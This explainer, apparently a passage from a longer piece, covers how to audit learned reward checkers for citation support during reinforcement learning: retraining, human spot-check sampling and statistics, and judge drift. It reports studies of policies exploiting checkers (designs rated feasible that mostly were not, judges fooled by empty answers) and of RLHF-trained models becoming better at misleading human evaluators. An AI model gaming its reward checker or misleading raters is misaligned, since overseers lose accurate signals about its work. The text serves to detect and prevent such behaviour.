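Cieślak and Łubiński observed this drop with learned checkers. On school mathematics problems, one checker tested whether the final answer was in the required format. Training the policy raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 42 to 98 percent, and the checker's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51. The AUC of a perfect format check would have fallen almost as far, from 0.922 to 0.519, and the learned checker still ranked successful answers above badly formatted ones 99.5 percent of the time. On an engine-design task, the AUC of a checker that tested whether designs were feasible fell from 0.80 to 0.51 as the share of feasible designs rose from 26 to 87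 percent.

A low AUC can still be a sign of real exploitation. In one of the paper's experiments, a generator learned to produce designs that the checker rated as 99.99 percent likely to be feasible, though only 1.8 percent of them were. The AUC dropped there too, so a developer can't tell from the AUC alone whether the generator is exploiting the checker.

The drop doesn't affect on-policy agreement when people judge citation support directly. They would see that the perfect checker was right about every citation.

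### What retraining on such data did

Cieślak and Łubiński retrained a checker in a task where policies designed programs to process heart signals. The checker judged whether each design stayed within limits on time and memory. They used two policies, one based on Llama and the other on Phi, and built two versions of the checker, a small neural network and a set of decision trees. Before retraining, the checker almost perfectly distinguished designs within the limits from those that exceeded them.

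The checker was retrained on the trained policies' outputs in three ways. The table shows its AUC on its own task, measured on outputs the policies produced before they were trained.

| Retraining data | Llama, network | Llama, trees | Phi, network | Phi, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| New outputs, labeled by overall success | 0.883 | 0.567 | 0.908 | 0.519 |
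| New outputs, labeled by the limits alone | 0.999 | 0.765 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| The same, plus outputs from before training | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Retraining on labels for overall success made the checker worse in all four cases, because it learned to reject designs that met the limits but failed for other reasons. The damage was larger on outputs from Gemma, a model whose outputs were not in the retraining data, where the AUC fell by 0.29 to 0.51. When the damaged checker screened 16 candidate designs for each task, the share of chosen designs that broke the limits rose by 1 to 6 percentage points. The on-policy score that retraining was meant to improve rose in two cases and fell in two.

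Correct labels were not always enough either, because the trained policies rarely broke the limits. After training, none of the scorable groups of Llama outputs contained a design that broke the limits, so a checker retrained on them had almost no examples of what to reject. Adding an equal number of outputs from before training fully restored the checker.

The same gap could arise with citations. In the earlier example, training removed all the plain mismatches and left only near misses. A checker retrained only on that policy's citations would get no examples of snippets on the wrong subject and might become worse at rejecting them. The policy could then return to plain mismatches.

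Cieślak and Łubiński recommend testing a component on its own failures and keeping those failures in the retraining data. For a citation checker, the developer would save unsupported citations from earlier stages of training, label them only for whether the source supports the claim, and use some for retraining and others for testing. In a small test on emotion labels in online comments, a checker with only eight examples of its own failures had an AUC of 0.545. Adding 80 random examples raised it only to 0.550, while adding 80 of its own failures raised it to 0.606. Gupta and Joshi report a similar pattern in a different setting, where correct labels for 20 percent of the problems prevented a policy's collapse if the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not if they chose them at random.

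When the current policy produces too few failures to test on, a developer can build two test sets from saved outputs with different, known values of q. If a checker scores 0.84 at q = 0.2 and 0.66 at q = 0.8, solving the formula for both sets gives A_own = 0.9 and A_cross = 0.6. The method assumes that the checker's accuracy on each kind of failure is the same in both sets. Saved outputs can also go out of date, and in one test A_own fell from 0.965 to 0.821 on unfamiliar data.

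The formula is exact, but the evidence about retraining is narrow. A program can calculate whether a design stays within its limits, while deciding whether a citation supports a claim takes judgment. The retrained checkers were also small, and nobody then trained a policy against them. The emotion experiment used real text, but the researchers acknowledge that they chose that pair of emotions after seeing the data.

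### Training a checker on manufactured errors

A developer can also make bad citations instead of waiting for the policy to write them. Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) did this in *SEVA* for a checker that decides whether a source supports a claim and explains its verdict. They found the kinds of error the checker missed most often and generated more examples of those. A program changed supported claims into unsupported ones, for example by replacing "Oxford" with "Cambridge" or adding that a result was statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini filtered out about 15 percent of the new examples.

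The experiment ran for four rounds on a 7-billion-parameter model. The first round only added written rules to the checker's instructions, and the other three retrained the checker on 1,122 to 7,787 examples. The table shows the checker's macro-F1 on four fixed benchmarks.

| | ClearFacts | FEVER | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 65.2 | 90.7 | 68.8 | 57.1 | 70.5 |
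| After new instructions | 64.5 | 90.2 | 69.9 | 57.7 | 70.6 |
| After the fourth round | 65.1 | 92.2 | 56.4 | 72.0 | 71.4 |

The new instructions had little effect. Retraining raised the checker's score by 14.9 points on HaluEval, which contains errors written by language models, but lowered it by 12.4 points on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. The drop on TruthfulQA appeared in the second round and persisted with seven times as much data.

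One claim was that eating carrots significantly improves night vision in healthy adults, but according to the source, extra vitamin A doesn't measurably help adults who already get enough. The checker rejected the claim before the retraining and accepted it after the third round. Yuan and colleagues think the manufactured errors, which were mostly wrong names and numbers, made the checker more lenient about overstatement. If so, a policy trained against the new checker would earn rewards for overstated claims like this one.

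Yuan and colleagues did not train a policy against the checker, and the manufactured claims did not come from one. They also did not include randomly chosen errors for comparison, so the experiment can't show that targeting the checker's weaknesses caused the trade-off.

Gupta and Joshi retrained a judge and used it to train a policy on mathematics problems. The original judge accepted certain short strings and empty answers as correct, and five of ten training runs collapsed. They searched for strings that it wrongly accepted and retrained it to reject them. The average number of false passes during training fell from 655 to 42, and the retrained judge prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original on two sets of problems. A new search still found strings that passed the retrained judge 9 to 31 percent of the time.

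The experiment used one policy and one judge. Learning to reject an empty answer is also easier than learning to notice that a source supports all but one clause of a claim, so the result is weaker evidence about the errors a citation policy is likely to exploit.

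## Checking the checker against human judgments during training

Retraining a checker helps only if the developer can tell when it has stopped agreeing with people. The direct test is to have people rate a sample of the citations the policy is currently writing and compare their ratings with the checker's verdicts. Neither the checker's own score nor a panel of judges can show whether the checker still agrees with people. The human review of the CaRR judge was one such check, done before reinforcement learning.

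### A spot-check step by step

The procedure below combines ordinary survey sampling with the rating method of Rashkin and colleagues.

1. Before training, the developer fixes the checkpoints, the number of citations to rate and the false-pass rate that would stop the run. Choosing a checkpoint after seeing the results makes it easy to pick one where the checker looks good.
2. At each checkpoint, the policy answers the same set of questions, none of them used in training, and the checker judges every citation.
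3. The developer draws one random sample from the citations the checker accepted and another from those it rejected. If the checker accepts 98 percent of citations, a single random sample of 400 would contain only about eight rejected ones.
4. The developer shuffles the two samples and hides the checker's verdicts from the raters. Each batch also includes some citations from the starting policy, so that the developer can notice if the raters become stricter or more lenient.
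5. Several raters read each claim in its context, then read the full source and decide whether it supports the whole claim. The majority decides.
6. The developer weights the results by how common accepted and rejected citations are in the policy's real output.
7. The developer reports the false-pass and false-fail rates for each checkpoint, with intervals.

Suppose the policy writes 10,000 citations at one checkpoint, and the checker accepts 9,000 of them. The raters judge 300 of the accepted citations and 100 of the rejected ones.

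| Checker's verdict | All citations | Rated | Unsupported, of those rated | Estimated unsupported, of all | Estimated supported, of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 9,000 | 300 | 30 (10%) | 900 | 8,100 |
| Rejected | 1,000 | 100 | 60 (60%) | 600 | 400 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 90 | 1,500 | 8,500 |

The false-pass rate is 900 / 1,500 = 60 percent, and the false-fail rate is 400 / 8,500 = 4.7 percent. Without the weighting in step 6, the false-pass rate would come out as 30 / 90 = 33 percent, because the sample contains a much larger share of rejected citations than the policy's real output does.

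The table shows that 10 percent of accepted citations are bad, which is the error rate for a reader who sees only those citations. But the false-pass rate is 60 percent, so a policy that writes a bad citation has a 60 percent chance of earning a reward for it.

To get an interval for the false-pass rate, the developer can start from the odds that the checker accepts an unsupported citation, which are 900 to 600, or 1.5. The logarithm of these odds has a variance of about

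(1 − a) / (300 × a) + (1 − r) / (100 × r),

where a = 0.10 is the unsupported share of the accepted sample and r = 0.60 is that of the rejected sample. This comes to 0.030 + 0.007 = 0.037. The 95 percent interval for the odds then runs from 1.03 to 2.18, which corresponds to a false-pass rate between 51 and 69 percent. The same method puts the false-fail rate between about 4 and 6 percent.

### How many citations to rate

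For a share e measured on n independent ratings, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(e(1 − e) / n). With 300 accepted citations and an error share of 10 percent, the margin is 3.4 percentage points.

The formula breaks down when the raters find no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. If 3 percent of the accepted citations were wrong, a sample of 100 would contain no errors about 5 percent of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). So even if the raters find no errors in a sample of 100, the 9,000 accepted citations could still have an error share of about 3 percent, or 270 bad citations.

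Published error rates for citation judges also have wide margins of error. In the benchmark by Leung and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini wrongly failed 18 percent of the supported pairs, but there were only 115 of these, so the margin of error is about 7 points either way.

Detecting a change in the unsupported share of accepted citations takes more ratings than measuring the share at one checkpoint. Suppose the share rises from 10 to 15 percent between two checkpoints. With 300 ratings at each, the margin of error on the difference is 5.3 points, so the developer would miss the rise about half the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, the developer would need about 680 ratings at each checkpoint.

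These figures assume that errors are independent, but citations in the same answer often share a source or a misreading. If the developer rates m citations from each answer and their errors have a correlation of ρ, n ratings are worth n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ) independent ones. Kohli used this formula for panels of judges. If the developer rates all 36 citations in each answer and the correlation is 0.1, 300 ratings are worth 67 independent ones, and the margin grows from 3.4 to 7.2 points. Drawing the 300 citations at random from about 280 answers avoids most of this loss.

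The rating work is manageable. Practiced raters in the study by Rashkin and colleagues took 73 seconds to judge a short conversational answer and 264 seconds to judge a summary of a news article, where the source was much longer. At those speeds, having five raters each judge 400 citations would take 41 to 147 hours in total, or about 200 to 730 hours for five checkpoints.

### Why agreement and kappa mislead

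The share of citations on which the checker and the raters agree, a single number a developer might prefer to track, depends on both the checker's accuracy and how many of the policy's citations are good. In the invented example below, training raises the share of supported citations from 50 to 95 percent. The last two columns compare a checker whose error rates stay the same with one whose false-pass rate triples.

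| | Early in training | Late, same checker | Late, exploited checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported citations | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| False-fail rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| False-pass rate | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Agreement | 87.5% | 94.3% | 92.3% |
| Kappa | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Unsupported share of accepted citations | 17.4% | 1.1% | 3.2% |

In the middle column, the checker still accepts 95 percent of supported citations and 20 percent of unsupported ones. Agreement rises anyway because the policy now writes mostly supported citations, which the checker judges more accurately. Kappa falls because it discounts agreement expected by chance, which is high when the checker and the human judges both accept nearly everything. A developer could mistake the rise in agreement for an improvement in the checker, or the fall in kappa for a deterioration.

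In the last column, the checker has deteriorated, but agreement is still higher than it was early in training, and the share of bad citations among accepted ones is lower. Only the false-pass rate both stays constant when the checker does and rises when the policy exploits the checker.

When most citations are good, even a useless checker can agree with human labels most of the time. Naboulsi (2026) encountered this problem in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, which measured how often language models invent references, using 40,840 citations from 12 openly available models. A program looked up each citation in scholarly and legal databases, and a language-model judge with web search re-examined those that the databases didn't confirm. The combined system was right on 96 percent of 50 citations that Naboulsi had labeled without seeing the verdicts, compared with 46 percent for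 the databases alone.

However, 44 of those 50 citations were real, so a judge that always answered "real" would have scored 88 percent. The system's lead of four citations was too small to rule out chance. Naboulsi then labeled 150 more citations, chosen to include many likely fabrications, and weighted the results to match the full collection. On this sample, the system scored 71.9 percent, compared with 54.6 percent for always answering "real," and caught 57 of 73 fabrications. The two samples came from different models and the second contained harder cases, so the drop from 96 to 71.9 percent doesn't mean the system got worse.

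### Combining a few ratings with many verdicts

The checker's verdicts cost little, so a developer will have thousands of them for every few hundred human ratings. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that uses both to estimate a quantity such as the share of supported citations:

estimate = average verdict on all citations + average of (rating − verdict) on the rated citations.

Verdicts and ratings are 1 for support and 0 for no support. The first term has little random error because it uses so many citations, but it includes the checker's mistakes. The second term uses a random sample to measure and correct for those mistakes. The estimate is right on average even with a poor checker, but it is less precise.

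In the first column of the table above, the checker accepts 57.5 percent of citations. Human raters would find that, in every 100 citations, it accepts 10 bad ones and rejects 2.5 good ones, so the correction is −7.5 points and the estimated share of good citations is 50 percent. With 300 human ratings and the checker's verdicts on 10,000 other citations, the margin of error is 4.0 points. With the 300 ratings alone, it would be 5.7 points, and reducing it to 4.0 would take about 590 ratings.

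The advantage can disappear later in training. In the middle column, nearly all ratings are 1, so the ratings alone give a precise estimate, and the checker's errors add more noise than its verdicts remove. Combining the 300 ratings with the verdicts is then only as precise as using about 240 ratings alone. Multiplying the verdicts in both terms by a suitable weight between 0 and 1 prevents this loss of precision. With the best weight, the combined estimate is as precise as one from about 680 ratings alone early in training and 440 later.

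The reweighted spot-check already provides most of this benefit, because its estimate that 85 percent of the policy's citations are supported uses the checker's verdicts on all 10,000. The more general method is most useful when the checker returns a graded score, such as a probability of support, since sorting citations into accepted and rejected discards that detail.

Both methods estimate the average true reward. A developer can use them to see that the policy has stopped improving, but they don't correct the verdicts on individual citations, which the training algorithm uses.

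### Why old ratings can't stand in for new ones

These corrections apply only to the kind of citations the raters saw. If the developer applied the early correction of −7.5 points to the middle column, where the checker accepts 91.25 percent, the estimate would be about 84 percent instead of 95, even though the checker hasn't changed.

Reusing the early error rates works better in this case. Solving the expected-reward formula from the noise argument for the true reward gives

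supported share = (accepted share − false-pass rate) / J,

where J is 1 minus both error rates. With the early rates, this gives (0.9125 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 95 percent, which is correct.

The formula fails when the policy learns to exploit the checker, which the spot-check is meant to detect. Suppose 70 percent of citations are supported throughout training, but the false-pass rate rises from 20 to 80 percent. The checker's acceptance rate then rises from 72.5 to 90.5 percent. Using the old error rates, the formula would estimate that 94 percent of citations are supported, so the developer would mistake the exploitation for a 24-point gain in supported citations.

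Godbole and Jia tested how well such corrections carry over between systems. They used the checker Bespoke-MiniCheck to estimate the share of unsupported claims in the outputs of six language models. They calibrated it on human labels for one model and applied the calibration to the other five. The table gives the average error of the estimates in percentage points.

| Kind of text | No correction | Error rates from another model | Threshold from another model |
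|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Answers to web search questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Summaries of recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Descriptions of Yelp businesses | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 |

Borrowed error rates made the estimates worse for three of the four kinds of text. For the last column, the researchers instead adjusted the score above which the checker accepts a claim until its total matched the human total for one model. This adjustment carried over much better, but it only makes false passes and false fails balance out in the total, so the checker can still be wrong about many individual claims.

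The corrections were worst when the calibration model made few errors. When Godbole and Jia estimated the checker's error rates on the model with the fewest unsupported claims, the average error on the CNN/Daily Mail summaries was 65.6 points, because that model made too few unsupported claims to estimate the false-pass rate. A late checkpoint could have the same problem, which is another reason to keep earlier unsupported citations in the audit set. The six models were separate finished systems, none trained against the checker, so the experiment doesn't measure how quickly ratings go out of date during a training run.

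Old ratings are still useful because a developer can rerun the checker on the same old citations to find out whether the checker itself has changed, separately from any change in the policy.

### A judge that changed during a study

Naboulsi also found two problems with the automated system. The first was that it accepted every citation the database lookup confirmed, without running the language-model judge on them. When Naboulsi hand-checked 20 of these citations, only 12 were right. Reviewing only rejected citations would have missed this error, so a spot-check also has to sample accepted ones.

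Naboulsi had the judge re-examine 6,852 of the citations that the databases had accepted. Among models trained to follow instructions, the corrections raised the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation from 57 to 74 percent when the prompt had asked for citations, but only from 32 to 34 percent when it had not. A checker with uneven errors can therefore distort comparisons as well as overall rates.

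The second problem was in the judge. Naboulsi had not recorded when the judge made each verdict, but the order of the output file showed two abrupt changes.

| Citations in order of judging | Judged with no recorded checking | Real | Fabricated | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 16,500 | 1.6% | 46.4% | 36.9% | 16.7% |
| Next 7,500 | 12.9% | 37.1% | 49.1% | 13.8% |
| Last 7,980 | 1.1% | 43.2% | 49.8% | 7.1% |

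In the middle period, the judge looked up less evidence and called more citations fabricated. Its lookups then recovered, but the share it called fabricated stayed near 50 percent. The mix of models, questions and prompts hardly changed between periods, so the judge had probably changed. Even on questions about well-known works, the share of citations judged real fell from 66 to 55 percent between the first two periods. Naboulsi could not determine the cause.

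To separate changes in the judge from changes in the citations, Naboulsi reran the judge on 500 citations from the first two periods, using identical prompts. About 17 percent of the verdicts changed in each period, and much of the change came from citations the judge had first called "unverifiable". For citations from the first period, 29 verdicts moved from "unverifiable" to "fabricated" and only 3 moved the other way. For the second period, 14 moved from "unverifiable" to "fabricated" and 14 from "unverifiable" to "real".

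Whether this affects the study's conclusions depends on whether the judge's errors changed equally in all the groups compared. Naboulsi found no sign that the shift differed between models at different stages of training. A test for differences between prompts gave a p-value of 0.04 partway through the judging, usually taken as evidence of a difference, but 0.12 once all the verdicts were in. This is a good argument for fixing the sample size in advance. A third test, based on how much checking the judge recorded, did find a difference, mainly for prompts that let the model decline to cite. That result is hard to interpret because the amount of checking depends partly on the citation.

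The study applies only partly to citation checking. Naboulsi didn't train a policy against the judge, and the judge decided whether a cited work exists. It never marked a real work as failing to support its claim. DR Tulu's judge reads snippets that the scoring program supplies, so it has no web search that could fail. But if a search-based checker changed like this during training, the developer could easily blame the policy for the extra rejections. Rerunning the checker on a fixed set of old citations at every checkpoint would show whether the checker had changed.

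### How reliable the raters are

Random rating errors distort a spot-check most late in training. In the study by Rashkin and colleagues, pairs of raters agreed on support about 90 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, each rater would be wrong about 5 percent of the time. If only 1.1 percent of accepted citations were unsupported, as in the middle column of the table on agreement, a single rater would mark about 6 percent as unsupported, mostly by mistake. A majority vote of five independent raters would mark about 1.2 percent.

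Majority voting doesn't remove errors that the raters share. Individual raters matched the expert consensus on whether the source supported the text in 86 percent of cases for news summaries and 78 percent for conversational answers. Most of the disagreements involved vague text. In one, an answer said John Mayer had created a charity, while the matching sentence in the source referred only to "mayer". The raters accepted the answer, and the experts did not. The experts had also marked some cases as acceptable either way, so some of the disagreements have no correct answer.

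Rashkin and colleagues suggest separating cases where human raters agree unanimously from those where they split. A developer could report the checker's false-pass rate for all citations and for the unanimous ones alone. If only the overall rate rises during training, the policy may be writing more borderline claims, and the developer would need clearer rating instructions before a new checker.

Raters also need enough knowledge of the subject. Naboulsi labeled all the citations himself, so the study has no measure of agreement between raters. He warns that adding an unqualified second rater could be worse than adding none. Someone who can't tell whether a legal reference leads to a real case would lower the agreement figure, and readers might wrongly blame the rating rules.

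### Missing context

Raters and checkers often judge claims from different evidence. Many checkers can't process a long source at once, so they split it into pieces and accept a claim if any one piece supports it. Godbole and Jia ran Bespoke-MiniCheck on the same long documents whole and in pieces of about 500 words. It accepted claims about 6 percent less often when the documents were split. The difference was concentrated in claims whose wording matched several parts of the document. In 8 of 11 datasets, splitting changed more than 10 percent of the verdicts on these claims from supported to unsupported.

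A checker that sees only an extract of the source may reject a citation because the extract omits the supporting sentence. Raters who read the whole source would count many of these rejections as false fails. They should judge the full source first, because seeing only the extract would hide the problem. After recording their answers, they can look at the extract in the cases where they disagreed with the checker. If it lacks the supporting sentence, the developer should fix the retrieval or the splitting, because retraining the checker to read better won't help.

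Raters won't be able to open some sources. In Naboulsi's re-examination of the 6,852 citations, the judge could not verify 188, and for at least 45 of these a website had refused access. Medical citations were the most affected. Dropping such cases makes the results look more certain than they are. If 15 of 300 accepted citations can't be opened and 30 of the rest are unsupported, the error rate is between 10 percent (if all 15 are sound) and 15 percent (if none are). Naboulsi repeated the main analysis counting every unverifiable citation as fabricated, and the conclusions held.

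### Do trained models get better at convincing raters?

Human ratings would also be a poor standard if training made a policy better at misleading the raters. In 2024, Wen and colleagues reported this effect for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. The models they trained to answer questions about long stories and to write programs became better at convincing human evaluators but not better at the tasks. They described the effect as unintended because nobody had rewarded deception directly.

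Other researchers later inspected the code for the story questions and found that the reward model never received the story. It received only the question, the possible answers and the policy's argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the story. The policy received such a short extract that, by GPT-4o's estimate, about 88 percent of the training questions were impossible to answer from it.

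They then reran one version of the experiment with the full story for both models, a newer policy model and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose with the reward to more than 70 percent, where guessing gives 50 percent. When they shortened the text again and kept the other changes, the policy learned little, but accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on the model or the prompt as well as on the missing text.

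Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators often lack the time to check a long source. The critics reran only the version with a general-purpose reward model and didn't repeat the human evaluation. They found that the programming experiment also cut off about a third of the task descriptions, but didn't rerun it. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. Their results are good evidence that the effect on the story questions is smaller than reported, but they don't show that raters are safe from persuasion.

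For citations, the dispute supports giving raters the full source and enough time to read it. A rater who sees only the claim can judge little except how convincing it sounds. Even when raters have the source, a policy could mislead them by choosing passages that leave out important context, as Nakano and colleagues warned about WebGPT.

A developer can test for this during the spot-check by planting errors. At each checkpoint, a person changes one detail, such as a date or a condition, in each of several supported claims from the policy, so that the source no longer supports them. The raters see these claims mixed with the rest. If they catch 90 percent of the planted errors in the starting policy's text but only 70 percent in the trained policy's, the trained policy's writing has become harder to check, and the spot-check is underestimating the false-pass rate. The planted errors would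 have to resemble the policy's own, since raters who catch a wrong date may still miss a small unsupported addition.
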